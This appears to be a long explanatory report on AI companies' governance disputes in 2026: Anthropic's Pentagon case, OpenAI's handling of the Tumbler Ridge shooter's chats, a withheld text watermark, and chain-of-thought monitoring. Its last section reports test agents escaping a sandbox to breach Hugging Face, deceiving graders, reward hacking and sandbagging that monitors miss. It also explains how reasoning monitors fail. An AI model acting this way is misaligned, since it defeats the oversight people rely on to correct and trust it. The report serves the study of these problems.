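Google employees opposed their managers in 2018, but at Anthropic the chief executive refused the Pentagon's terms, so staff who agreed with him had less to protest about. Their influence is easier to see later, when executives sought a settlement. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* that researchers "complicated" Anthropic's efforts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Curi does not describe what they did or which terms they opposed, so it is unclear whether they prevented a deal or only slowed the talks.

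Anthropic had reason to worry about how staff would react to a compromise. It told the court that dropping the two limits would contradict its values and undermine the purpose its founders created it to serve. Employees who joined because of that purpose might well have left if the company had given way. This pressure on Amodei is an inference, and he also argued for the limits himself.

A message Amodei wrote to employees on February 27 made the talks harder. In it, he called the protections in OpenAI's agreement "safety theater" and accused OpenAI and the Pentagon of lying about them. He also wrote that the Pentagon disliked Anthropic because the company had not supported Trump, had backed AI regulation and had kept to its limits. The Information published the message on March 4.

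The next day, in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, Amodei (2026) apologised for the tone of his post to staff. He said the post did not reflect his considered views and that Anthropic had not leaked it. The post is good evidence of how he explained the dispute to staff that evening, but weaker evidence about OpenAI's agreement, because he was angry and runs a competitor. The government later cited the post in court as a reason to distrust Anthropic, although Lin noted that it became public only after Hegseth had signed the designation.

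Some OpenAI and Google employees filed an appeals court brief on March 13 supporting Anthropic against the Department of War, a customer of their own employers. They signed in their personal capacities, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. In a brief filed in California, 38 people working at AI companies argued that the government's actions would discourage the experts who best understood AI from debating its risks. The briefs are a poor guide to what staff thought of their own employers' military contracts, since someone could approve of those contracts and still agree with this argument.

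Lin cited the California brief in support of her finding that the punishment would deter people from speaking. Curi credits employees with helping to change OpenAI's politics. Its president, Greg Brockman, dropped plans to give another $25 million to a political group that some researchers had criticised, and the company began supporting some state AI bills. An OpenAI spokesperson acknowledged the internal debate but said the company ultimately based its positions on what it saw in its own technology. These changes concerned regulation rather than defence contracts. Anthropic kept its two restrictions, but the Pentagon did not drop its demand.

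### Two courts and two laws

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two separate laws, which sent the company's challenges to different courts. They reached opposite results within a month.

| | District court in California, August 27 | Appeals court in Washington, September 25 |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a military procurement law | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
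| Who can pose the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system | "Any person" who may manipulate a product so that it fails to work |
| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish Anthropic's public criticism | Because Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Result | Struck down the designation | Upheld the designation, 2–1 |

The different definitions explain much of the conflict. Bot Mutiny quotes the appeals court as having "no quarrel" with Lin's conclusions under the narrower law. The court's majority was willing to assume Anthropic had "noble intentions" but held that only the company's actions mattered.

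The courts disagreed about why the government had acted. Lin relied partly on a memo in which Michael wrote that the risk had grown as Anthropic became "increasingly hostile" in the press. She also noted that officials had given the company high security clearance while the same restrictions were in force, and that Michael emailed Amodei the day after the designation to say they were "very close" to an agreement. The government replied that Amodei had spoken about AI safety for years, and that it acted only after Anthropic refused its terms. The appeals court accepted a version of that argument. Lin's evidence strongly suggests that the public criticism played a part, but the refusal clearly mattered too, since Hegseth had set a deadline for Anthropic's answer.

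Both courts also considered what Anthropic could do to Claude. In March Michael warned that the company might alter the model or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic provided evidence that it could do neither, and the government argued instead that Anthropic might train future versions to behave differently. The appeals court found that risk sufficient because the Pentagon would need new versions. Lin answered that many other suppliers could tamper with an update in the same way, and that the Pentagon and its contractors test each new Claude model before using it.

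The majority had identified a real weakness in the distinction between use restrictions and capability restrictions. A developer can turn the first into the second by training its next model to refuse. But Lin better explains why the government singled out Anthropic. At a hearing in May, two judges who later ruled for the Pentagon worried that AI models were unpredictable, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label*. Anthropic had made much the same point when it refused to let the Pentagon use Claude in autonomous weapons.

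Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the 2018 law covers deceptive, subversive acts, and that a contractor does not commit such acts by openly enforcing its own terms. She also warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same label.

On October 13, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) quotes its argument that the ruling gives Hegseth "virtually unchecked power" over contractors. Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted on November 20 that the court would probably agree, because it had reversed pro-government rulings in three major cases since 2018. The court had not ruled on the request by early December, and until it does, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its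 supply chain. Lin's ruling still blocks Trump's ban across the rest of the government and Hegseth's order that contractors stop all business with the company, as Reuters noted in *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

### Who should decide

The case for the government rests on accountability, because voters can replace a president who misuses the military but have no say over who runs Anthropic. The America First Policy Institute filed the only outside brief supporting the Pentagon in the appeals court. Its lawyer Joel Thayer accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but he objects to a company becoming part of military systems "while reserving a private veto over lawful operations". There is also a practical concern that if every supplier set its own rules, officers planning an operation would have to know which tasks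 each model could be used for, and a disagreement could arise at a critical moment.

Amodei conceded much of this, writing that the military, not private companies, makes military decisions. The case for letting a developer refuse is strongest when the refusal rests on knowledge of the product. Anthropic trained Claude and tested how it fails, so its judgement that the model is too unreliable for a weapon deserves weight even from people who think the military should decide how to fight. The surveillance ban is harder to defend on those grounds because it rests more on a view about what the law ought to forbid. Its defenders can reply that companies often turn down legal work for moral reasons. Limiting the Pentagon to lawful uses is also less reassuring on secret networks than it would be elsewhere, because few outsiders can see how it uses AI there.

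These principles are easier to reconcile before a contract than after one. If Anthropic sets its terms in advance and the Pentagon dislikes them, the Pentagon can buy from someone else, and each decides what it is responsible for. Once Claude is built into contractors' software, the Pentagon cannot replace it quickly. It gave its own offices up to 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. But Anthropic's two limits had been in its Pentagon policy from the start, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help with a move to another supplier.

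The government could have protected its right to choose its tools by ending the Pentagon agreement with Anthropic, which was worth at most about $100 million a year. Its penalties went further. Anthropic estimated that it would lose several billion dollars of revenue in 2026 if all the government's measures took full effect, mostly because other customers would leave. The wider penalties also put pressure on every other developer whose staff might want similar limits.

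Even without penalties, a developer that refuses alone may achieve little. OpenAI's agreement with the Pentagon gave the department another supplier on the day it lost patience with Anthropic. The agreement contained its own protections, but Amodei disputed their value. A company that withholds its weights faces the same problem if a rival publishes a similar model. Anthropic's refusal can keep Claude out of autonomous weapons, but other companies' models could still be used in them unless those companies adopt similar limits or a law binds every developer.

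## Reading users' conversations and reporting threats

A developer can read almost everything that ordinary users type to a chatbot running on its own servers. It cannot do this when people run published weights at home, and Anthropic could not see what the Pentagon asked Claude to do on secret networks. When a developer can read conversations, its staff have to decide which ones to examine and what to do when someone seems to be planning to kill people. OpenAI employees disagreed about one such user in June 2025, eight months before she carried out a school shooting.

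### From an automated flag to the police

OpenAI set out its procedure in April 2026 in OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026). It has five steps:

1. Software scans what users write and how their accounts behave. The tools include classifiers, AI models that reason about a conversation, blocklists, and hash-matching, which recognises copies of known illegal files.
2. A trained reviewer reads the flagged exchange, the conversation around it and any relevant pattern in the user's earlier behaviour.
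3. The reviewer dismisses the flag, bans the user or passes the case on. A ban can cover the person's other accounts, and the person can appeal.
4. Investigators assess the most worrying cases against a fixed set of criteria. Mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones.
5. If OpenAI finds "an imminent and credible risk of harm to others", it makes a referral, which means that it reports the user to the police.

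Asking for help with violence breaks OpenAI's rules, and the company can immediately ban a user who does so, whether or not they mean to hurt anybody. It refers a user to the police only if it believes that a real attack may be coming soon, so most bans for violence don't lead to a referral.

OpenAI added a milder response in December 2026. It now warns some users during the chat or temporarily pauses their accounts, under a programme it developed with Moonshot, a violence-prevention group unrelated to the Chinese AI company.

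The April policy limits reviewers' access to user information and binds them to confidentiality, but it does not specify when OpenAI deletes flagged conversations. OpenAI can evidently keep messages for years, because those the Tumbler Ridge shooter had sent since August 2023 still existed after the attack in 2026. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) used leaked documents to show that other people also read ChatGPT users' prompts to improve OpenAI's models, and that some of those prompts contain sensitive personal details.

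OpenAI's investigators used to concentrate on fraud, foreign influence campaigns and child exploitation rather than violence or distress, according to Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*. Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help* describes the team that reads the most disturbing conversations as a tiny group that could not keep up with them.

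Referrals differ from requests by the authorities. Under a policy that took effect in January 2026, OpenAI gives government agencies user data only in response to valid legal process, or when it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury (OpenAI, 2026). OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists 146 requests for the content of conversations and 28 emergency requests in the first half of 2026. In the same six months, OpenAI sent 126,597 reports to the American clearing house for child exploitation. The law requires those reports, but OpenAI writes its own rules for reporting threats of violence, so employees can argue about where the threshold should be and managers can change it.

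### The Tumbler Ridge case

Jesse Van Rootselaar, a teenager from Tumbler Ridge in British Columbia, described scenes of gun violence to ChatGPT over several days in June 2025. OpenAI's software flagged the conversations for review. About a dozen employees discussed them, and some urged senior managers to contact Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*, which summarises a report in The Wall Street Journal. The managers decided against it, and OpenAI banned the account. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that the activity had not shown a "credible and imminent risk of serious physical harm to others".

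Two days after the ban, Van Rootselaar was using ChatGPT through another account, according to 凤凰网科技's *美媒披露2.8万条对话* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Journal's later analysis of more than 28,000 of the messages. The summary describes her logging in to an account she already had, while a federal judge's order describes her creating one after the ban. The difference affects what OpenAI needed to fix, since a system that watches for banned people signing up again could miss an existing account. OpenAI's system for finding repeat offenders failed to catch the second account, and the company learned of it only after her name became public.

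The Journal found at least 39 conversations in which Van Rootselaar imagined a mass shooting, and some details from the chats later appeared in the case. ChatGPT tried to discourage her in more than 2,000 messages, but she still got some information about violence by rewording a question, asking for a new answer or presenting the subject as fiction. OpenAI told a court that the model had refused her requests more than 1,800 times and recommended professional help more than 500 times, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Moves to Dismiss Tumbler Ridge Lawsuits* (2026). Both accounts can be true, because someone who keeps asking can get information even if the safeguards fail only occasionally. OpenAI also said that her use of ChatGPT fell by more than 90% after she complained about newer versions and wrote that she would use another company's model.

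On February 10, 2026, Van Rootselaar, who was 18, killed her mother and 11-year-old half-brother at home. She then killed five students and an educational assistant at the local secondary school and wounded about 25 other people before killing herself. OpenAI contacted the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP) after the attack and had confirmed the earlier ban by February 21, as Bloomberg's *OpenAI Flagged Canada Suspect Eight Months Before Mass Shooting* (2026) reported.

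Canadian ministers called OpenAI to a meeting three days later. Sean Fraser, the justice minister, said the government would impose changes if the company did not make them quickly. In a letter to the ministers on February 26, O'Leary (2026), OpenAI's vice president of global policy, promised a direct line to Canadian police, better detection of banned users who return and regular checks of the thresholds in its automated systems. She also wrote that OpenAI would refer the June account to police under its newer rules "if it were discovered today".

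The main change was to what OpenAI counts as an imminent and credible risk. The company now accepts that a user may be dangerous even if they have not told ChatGPT the target, the weapon and the date. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had brought in outside experts to refine the criteria "several months ago", so at least some of this work began before the shooting. If the new criteria were already in force by then, OpenAI could have used them to re-examine accounts it had recently banned for violence. O'Leary does not mention any such review in her letter. It would have taken fairly little work, since investigators had already read those files and knew which ones they had disagreed about.

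Altman apologised in April in a letter to the town's newspaper, writing that he was "deeply sorry" OpenAI had not told the police about the account it banned in June (Turki, 2026, *OpenAI apologizes for not reporting Canada mass shooter*). David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, called the apology "necessary, and yet grossly insufficient". Eby had already called for a single national threshold at which AI companies must report a user (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Sam Altman apologizes to Canadian town where OpenAI failed to alert police*).

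### Who overruled the investigators

Seven victims' families sued OpenAI and Altman in April. On September 2, thirty more people who had been at the school, including students and teachers, filed suits. They newly alleged that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations and politics, had overruled the investigators. Chris Lehane, a veteran political strategist, heads the team. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported the allegation and a denial from Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer.

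| | The plaintiffs | OpenAI | The Journal's sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the reviewers thought | They saw a credible threat to real people and recommended telling the RCMP | The company found no credible and imminent planning | Some of about a dozen staff saw a possible real attack and wanted to contact police |
| Who made the decision | Lehane or someone under him, with Altman's approval | Lehane had no part in it; the investigators and lawyers report to Kwon | Managers and lawyers |
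| Why they made it | To protect the company's image | The case fell below the threshold; politics and public relations played no part | They judged the messages to be fantasy and were concerned about privacy |

The claim that managers rejected a recommendation from their own staff is well supported. People who spoke to the Journal made it, and Kwon did not deny it in his statement to Bond. The plaintiffs say that two of the employees who reviewed the account recommended contacting the authorities (McIntyre 2026, *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits*). Two is compatible with the Journal's "some", but it would mean that most of the dozen either disagreed or did not take a clear position.

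The claim about Lehane is much weaker. Plaintiffs make it in one complaint "on information and belief", a legal phrase for something they think is true but cannot yet prove. Kwon said it was "absolutely false" that Lehane was involved in the decision or that the investigators report to him. Kwon has an interest here, because his denial places the decision in the departments he runs. But the denial fits the Journal's account that managers and lawyers decided, and the plaintiffs have not published a document or named a witness that contradicts it.

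British Columbia filed its own suit on September 21, alleging that Altman and other leaders overruled the safety team. Bot Mutiny's *British Columbia Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman Over Tumbler Ridge School Shooting* (2026) notes that the province cites the whistleblowers who spoke to the Journal, so the suit provides little independent confirmation. Most accounts of the staff debate rely on the same newspaper's reporting, and perhaps on the same few people, so the number of accounts adds little to the evidence.

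The motive is also harder to establish than the decision. Concern for a user's privacy and concern about bad publicity could both be reasons not to call the police. In August 2025, two months after the ban, OpenAI disclosed in a blog post that it might report users who threatened others. Al-Sibai described people as "incensed" by the news. Managers who expected such a reaction could have described their concern as privacy or reputation and meant much the same thing.

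### Whether OpenAI had a duty to warn

By November OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the shooting, and it asked a federal court in California to dismiss all of them. Mark Stacey, whose wife was killed at the school, relies on a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for some users, including Van Rootselaar. OpenAI replied that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist. It also pointed out that the therapist's duty applies when a patient threatens "a readily identifiable person".

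The second reply is more interesting because OpenAI has moved away from that standard in its own rules and now makes referrals even when the user has not named a target. A company can do more than the law requires, and if courts treated every voluntary improvement as proof of an earlier duty, companies would have a reason not to improve. Still, OpenAI has written that it would report the same account today, which makes it difficult to argue that a referral would have been unreasonable in 2025.

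OpenAI also argues that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots, as it covers books and video games. That argument applies more to what ChatGPT told Van Rootselaar than to whether employees should have called the police.

The two sides had tried mediation. Eby said OpenAI walked away from it, which he called inexcusable (The Canadian Press, *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits*, 2026). Kwon had said a day earlier that the company was treating the litigation with respect and would keep taking part in good faith. The province's attorney general, Niki Sharma, then said OpenAI had refused to give the province the chat history (Weichel, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*, 2026).

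OpenAI asked the court to keep the chats secret, citing the police investigation, provincial privacy law and an American law on stored communications. Judge Jacqueline Scott Corley rejected the request on December 3. She noted that neither the RCMP nor the province had asked for secrecy, and that no one in British Columbia had asserted a privacy interest. The Canadian Press' *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026) reported that she allowed only narrow redactions, including for advice on making weapons.

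The conversations will help outsiders judge whether the reviewers were right to be alarmed, but to learn who overruled the reviewers, outsiders would need messages between employees. The plaintiffs could demand those messages if the case survives OpenAI's motion to dismiss. Otherwise, they may never see them.

### Arguments over the threshold

The main argument for reporting more users is that the police can find out things the company can't. An OpenAI reviewer sees what someone typed, but an officer can ask whether that person owns a gun, has threatened classmates or is already known to a doctor. Van Rootselaar had allegedly simulated a shooting in a shopping mall on the gaming platform Roblox and discussed gun enthusiasts' videos online. Each company had only part of the information, which looked like fantasy, and nobody was in a position to combine it.

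A ban is also a poor substitute for a referral. A dangerous person who is banned learns that the company has noticed them and remains free to continue elsewhere. In this case, the ban interrupted her use of ChatGPT for two days. ASIS International, an association of security professionals, describes another case, in which a 16-year-old in Finland spent months refining an attack plan with a chatbot before stabbing three classmates in May 2025.

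Tim Marple, who worked on OpenAI's investigations team in 2024, goes further and objects to leaving the decision with the company. He told Bond that only people who profit from the product examine its safety systems. A legal duty to report would remove the commercial pressure he describes, but it could also lead companies to report almost anything, because they would face a penalty for missing an attack but not for sending the police to the wrong house.

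The first argument against a lower threshold is privacy, because people tell ChatGPT things they would not tell a friend. Most of those who write about killing someone are angry, frightened or writing a story. A visit from armed police can be dangerous for a person in a mental health crisis. If the police serve an authoritarian government, a referral could put a user in danger over a political remark.

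A more practical objection is that users will change what they say. If teenagers learn that mentioning a violent thought may lead to a police visit, some will stop mentioning such thoughts, and ChatGPT won't be able to direct them to help. Users who intend harm can move to an open-weight model that nobody monitors. OpenAI accepted part of this reasoning for suicide. In August 2025, OpenAI's *Helping people when they need it most* said the company was not referring self-harm cases to the police because of "the uniquely private nature of ChatGPT interactions".

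The company has since looked for people other than the police to alert. If it detects acute distress in a teenager, it may notify parents who have linked their account to the teenager's, but it doesn't show them the conversations. In April 2026 it said it would soon let adults name a trusted contact. These measures are better suited to users who are mainly a danger to themselves than to users who plan to attack their own family, as Van Rootselaar did.

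### Why most alarms are false

Much of this disagreement arises because people planning attacks are so rare that even software that almost never misjudges a user can flag mostly harmless people. Suppose, as an invented example, that a chatbot has a billion users and 100 of them are planning an attack. If the software flags 90% of the planners and wrongly flags only one in every 100,000 of the other users, it will produce 90 true flags and about 10,000 false ones. More than 99% of the people it flags will be harmless.

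If the company sent every flag to the police, officers would visit about 111 harmless people for each planner. Human review makes the system workable. If reviewers spent half an hour on each of the 10,090 flagged users, the work would take about 5,000 hours, or less than three people's full-time work for a year. The software's accuracy matters a great deal, because falsely flagging one user in every 1,000 would produce a million files and require about 250 full-time reviewers.

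The reviewers must then decide how sure they need to be to refer a user. The table compares a strict threshold with a lower one, again using invented figures. Under the strict threshold, reviewers refer 70% of the planners they see and 1% of the harmless users. Under the lower one, they refer 90% of the planners and 10% of the harmless users.

| | Strict threshold | Lower threshold |
|---|---|---|
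| Planners referred to police | 63 | 81 |
| Harmless users referred to police | 100 | 1,000 |
| Share of referrals that concern a planner | 39% | 7% |
| Planners nobody reports, out of 100 | 37 | 19 |

Lowering the threshold brings 18 more planners to the attention of the police and sends officers to 900 more harmless people, or 50 for each additional planner. Someone who thinks of the victims at Tumbler Ridge may readily accept that. It looks worse if many planners would never have acted, if the police can do little without a crime, if some of the 900 visits end badly, or if so many referrals lead nowhere that the police stop taking them seriously.

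Two employees can agree about every fact in a file and still disagree about whether to call the police. Reviewers who have just read a detailed fantasy of a school shooting are likely to think about that one case, while a lawyer writing the rule has to think about everyone it will apply to. The lawyer's view is not necessarily wiser, because human reviewers are there to use details that a general rule leaves out. When several trained reviewers are alarmed by the same file, their alarm is evidence that the threat may be serious.

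In the Tumbler Ridge case, the detection software worked and the reviewers noticed the danger. The decision about the first account depended on the reporting threshold and on who had the authority to apply it, though better detection would have helped with the second account.

OpenAI has published too little to show its current threshold for referring users to law enforcement. It reported making more than 200 referrals in the third quarter of 2026. Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, pointed out that the company gave no baseline, so outsiders cannot tell whether the number has risen. OpenAI also did not say how many of the referrals concerned a real danger, the figure that would help most in judging the policy.

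The announcement came with new limits on ChatGPT. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026), the model will give everyone less detail about past mass attacks and will become more cautious after warning signs in recent chats. OpenAI is also working to apply the stricter limits to users it believes are under 18, even if they show no sign of violent intent. Constantin's *ChatGPT teen safety* (2026) says the first Community Safety Report is due in 2027. That report would be much more useful if it included the number of flags, reviews and referrals, and what the police found.

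### The text watermark OpenAI held back

OpenAI staff had earlier disagreed about whether to make users' activity easier to trace. The Wall Street Journal reported in August 2024 that the company had a tool for identifying text written by ChatGPT and had been ready to release it for about a year. Employees had debated the tool for roughly two years. Teachers wanted such a tool to catch students who handed in ChatGPT's work as their own.

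The tool relied on a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern in the choice of words. A language model usually has several reasonable options for the next word and picks among them partly at random. A watermarking system replaces some of that randomness with a secret rule, and anyone who knows the rule can test whether a text follows it too often to be a coincidence.

In a simplified version, the rule marks half of the possible words at each point as "favoured". A human writer who doesn't know the rule will use favoured words about 50% of the time. Suppose the watermarked model uses them 60% of the time. In a text of 1,000 words, it would use about 600 favoured words where chance would give about 500, with a typical variation of 16 either way. An excess of 100 is practically impossible by luck. In a text of 25 words, the model would use about 15 where chance would give 12 or 13, a difference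 that could easily be luck.

This is why internal documents that the Journal saw put the tool's effectiveness at 99.9% only when ChatGPT had written enough new text. The figure does not show how the remaining errors divide between missed ChatGPT essays and false accusations. If one in 1,000 human-written essays set off the detector, a school system that checked a million of them would falsely accuse 1,000 students.

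The company's surveys from April 2023 supported both sides. People around the world favoured an AI detection tool by about four to one. But 69% of the ChatGPT users surveyed thought the technology would lead to false accusations, and nearly 30% said they would use ChatGPT less if it had a watermark and a rival did not.

Employees who wanted to release the tool argued that its benefits far outweighed its drawbacks. A company spokeswoman called the method technically promising but said it carried important risks, including a disproportionate effect on non-native English speakers. They may use ChatGPT to polish their own writing, and a detector could put them under suspicion for doing so. OpenAI also acknowledged that people could remove the watermark by translating the text or having another model reword it. According to the Journal, senior staff agreed at a meeting in June 2024 that the watermark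 worked well, but they were still concerned about the user survey.

The objection about evasion was right that a determined cheat could defeat the tool, but many students would not have bothered, and catching them would still have helped teachers. The survey result gave OpenAI a commercial reason to wait, but that reason depended on what competitors did. If every chatbot had used a watermark, users could not have avoided it by switching.

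In October 2024 a competitor, Google DeepMind, published its own text watermark, SynthID-Text, and released the code. It had tested the method on nearly 20 million Gemini answers and found that users rated watermarked and ordinary answers about equally. This removed the possible objection that a watermark would make the writing worse, and showed that a large company could use one in a popular product.

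The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires companies to mark AI-generated text, images and audio in a form that software can detect, as far as this is technically feasible. This requirement was originally due to start in August 2026. A rule that binds everyone addresses the worry in OpenAI's survey better than a voluntary promise, although people who run their own copies of open-weight models can omit the watermark.

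It is unclear whether OpenAI has switched on its 2024 tool for watermarking ChatGPT's text. In June 2026 OpenAI (2026) included deepfakes and the origin of online content in its public policy agenda, so it still treats the wider problem as one for governments. Watermarking is much less intrusive than reading conversations, since a watermark shows which company's model wrote a text without revealing who asked for it.

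## Releasing a model that is harder to monitor

Developers also have to monitor their own models. Many models now work as agents, using software tools and taking many steps without a person approving each one. OpenAI checks its agents largely by reading the reasoning they write down. In September 2026 it released GPT-6 Astra, whose written reasoning reveals less than its predecessor's.

### Reading a model's reasoning

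Many current models write out their reasoning, which researchers call the chain of thought, before they answer or act. In model monitoring, a second AI model usually reads this text and a record of the first model's actions, and flags anything suspicious. The company can then block the action or ask a person to review it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why a model's written reasoning is worth reading. A model can do only a limited amount of calculation before it writes the next word, so to solve a long problem it has to write down intermediate results and reuse them, much as a person does long division on paper. Developers also usually reward only the final answer, so training gives the model no direct incentive to make its reasoning look innocent. Some models have written "Let's hack" before cheating on a test. *Monitoring Reasoning Models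 for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues) found that reading the reasoning could catch cheating far better than watching actions and outputs alone.

The reasoning is most useful when a model's actions are ambiguous. Suppose a model scores 60% on a test of dangerous biological knowledge. It may know no more than that, or it may have deliberately answered some questions wrong, which researchers call sandbagging. The answers would look the same in both cases, but the reasoning might show which was true.

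*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) lists three ways monitoring can still fail: the reasoning may leave out the relevant information, it may be hard to understand, or the monitor may draw the wrong conclusion from clear text. A model can also do easy tasks without writing out any reasoning. If a developer penalises a model for suspicious reasoning, the model may learn to stop writing about misbehaviour without behaving any better. Innocent-looking reasoning is therefore much weaker evidence of good behaviour than incriminating reasoning is of misbehaviour.

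OpenAI has tried to avoid putting pressure on its models' chains of thought. Pachocki (2026) wrote in *An Alien Mind* that the company hid its first reasoning model's chain of thought from users mainly so that nobody would need to make it presentable. A secondary reason, he wrote, was that hiding it made the model harder for competitors to copy.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an experimental model it did not plan to release. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities and tried to cut the test environment off from the internet. The agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, while looking for answers to the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident attributes most of the intrusion to the experimental model.

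| Date in 2026 | What the agents did | What OpenAI staff did |
|---|---|---|
| June 27 | Scanned OpenAI's research network | Investigated an alert and advised that the test could continue |
| July 5 | Had taken over an internal software service | Shut the service down, rebuilt it and resumed tests two days later |
| July 8 | Reached the internet | Did not notice |
| July 11–13 | Broke into Hugging Face | Did not notice |
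| July 17 | Still had access to some of OpenAI's systems | Asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether a breach it had announced affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19–20 | Gained more control over OpenAI's systems | Investigated a new alert and linked the breach to OpenAI's own agents |

OpenAI made that link nine days after its agents first got into Hugging Face. Staff had also missed an earlier sign in May, when one team saw agents leaving messages for each other. OpenAI's training may have encouraged some of the behaviour, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). In one training task, an agent earned a reward by copying a hidden program it was supposed to recreate.

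Before the incident, OpenAI had mainly monitored the reasoning of agents that employees used for coding, and had paid less attention to research tests. Afterwards it extended the monitoring to training and testing. OpenAI says its newer system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. That estimate benefits from hindsight, and an alert helps only if staff act on it. In June, staff investigated an alert and let the test continue. Under the new rules, they must pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false.

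Written reasoning also helped investigators work out what agents had done. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a six-day investigation at OpenAI's offices. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary, about 1,200 agents in separate test environments had used an unauthorised message board. Greenblatt, who works at the non-profit Redwood Research, later said the investigators had relied heavily on the agents' reasoning. OpenAI also found that the agents were very explicit in their reasoning about trying to deceive the test's graders.

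OpenAI therefore needed written reasoning after July, both to raise an alarm and to investigate afterwards. It released Astra six weeks after disclosing the incident.

### The reported change to Astra's design

In early September, The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that recurrent depth, a technique that improved Astra's performance, would also make less of the model's thinking visible. The technique had worried people inside OpenAI and elsewhere in the industry.

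A language model processes text through a stack of layers, each of which does part of the calculation. With recurrent depth, the model runs some layers several times before it writes the next word. For example, if a model has 100 layers and runs 20 of them three times, it does 140 layers' worth of calculation. Kahn (2026), in *AI experts worry OpenAI's Astra model may be a dangerous step*, explains that the technique can reduce the computing power needed for each request, which is useful when business customers are complaining about costs. But recurrent depth also moves some of the reasoning out of the text and into internal calculations that people cannot easily read.

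Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. *Astra Is Hard to Monitor* (2026), by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes a post in which Greenblatt wrote that this might be the worst development for AI safety so far. Greenblatt's biggest concern was that companies would extend the technique until models reasoned almost entirely without words. Several experts similarly told Kahn that they worried less about Astra than about the example it set.

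Pachocki replied within hours that he wanted to prevent a "race into unmonitorability" caused by confused reporting. He said the depth of OpenAI's leading models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". By depth he meant roughly how many calculation steps a model can do in a row before writing a word. He agreed that monitoring was becoming harder, but said the reasons did not depend on changes to the models' design.

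Some critics found this reassuring. Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called it "great news" that the change was smaller than he had assumed. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind was not too worried about a model with twice GPT-4's effective layers, but feared that companies would keep adding more. Pachocki's figure counters the most extreme version of the criticism, but outsiders had to take his word for it because OpenAI had not published details of the design.

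### What OpenAI measured

OpenAI released Astra on September 3 and disclosed the same day that it was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "substantial decrease" in how much the model's reasoning reveals about misbehaviour. The card also reports better behaviour in most of OpenAI's tests.

| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Followed instructions about how to write its reasoning, in medium-length samples | 16.1% | 60.9% |
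| Followed such instructions in tests by the UK's AI Security Institute | 48% | 93% |
| Length of maths problem it could solve half the time without written reasoning | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |
| Sandbagged answers a monitor caught from reasoning alone, after testers told the model to avoid detection | Nearly 100% | Below 11% |
| Attacked an off-limits system during very hard hacking tests | 55.4% | 0% |
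| Serious misbehaviour flagged in 54,218 simulated coding tasks | 73 cases | 34 cases |

A model's control over its reasoning matters because a model that can change its reasoning on request might also be able to make it misleading. The minutes in the maths test are how long a person would take to solve the problems. The institute warned that Astra's result might be too high because the model could have seen some of the problems in training.

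Monitors did much better when they could see Astra's actions as well as its reasoning. In OpenAI's sabotage test, a specialised monitor with full access missed almost nothing. Monitors that saw only actions did better on Astra than on Sol, though in one test this was because Astra was worse at hiding what it had done. But across OpenAI's standard tests, a monitor that saw both reasoning and actions generally did worse on Astra than on Sol.

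Sandbagging is a more serious gap. OpenAI concluded that if Astra sandbagged covertly, the company "would likely be unable to catch it reliably". Part of this problem predates Astra, because one layer of OpenAI's working monitoring system caught almost no sandbagging by either model on questions about dangerous knowledge.

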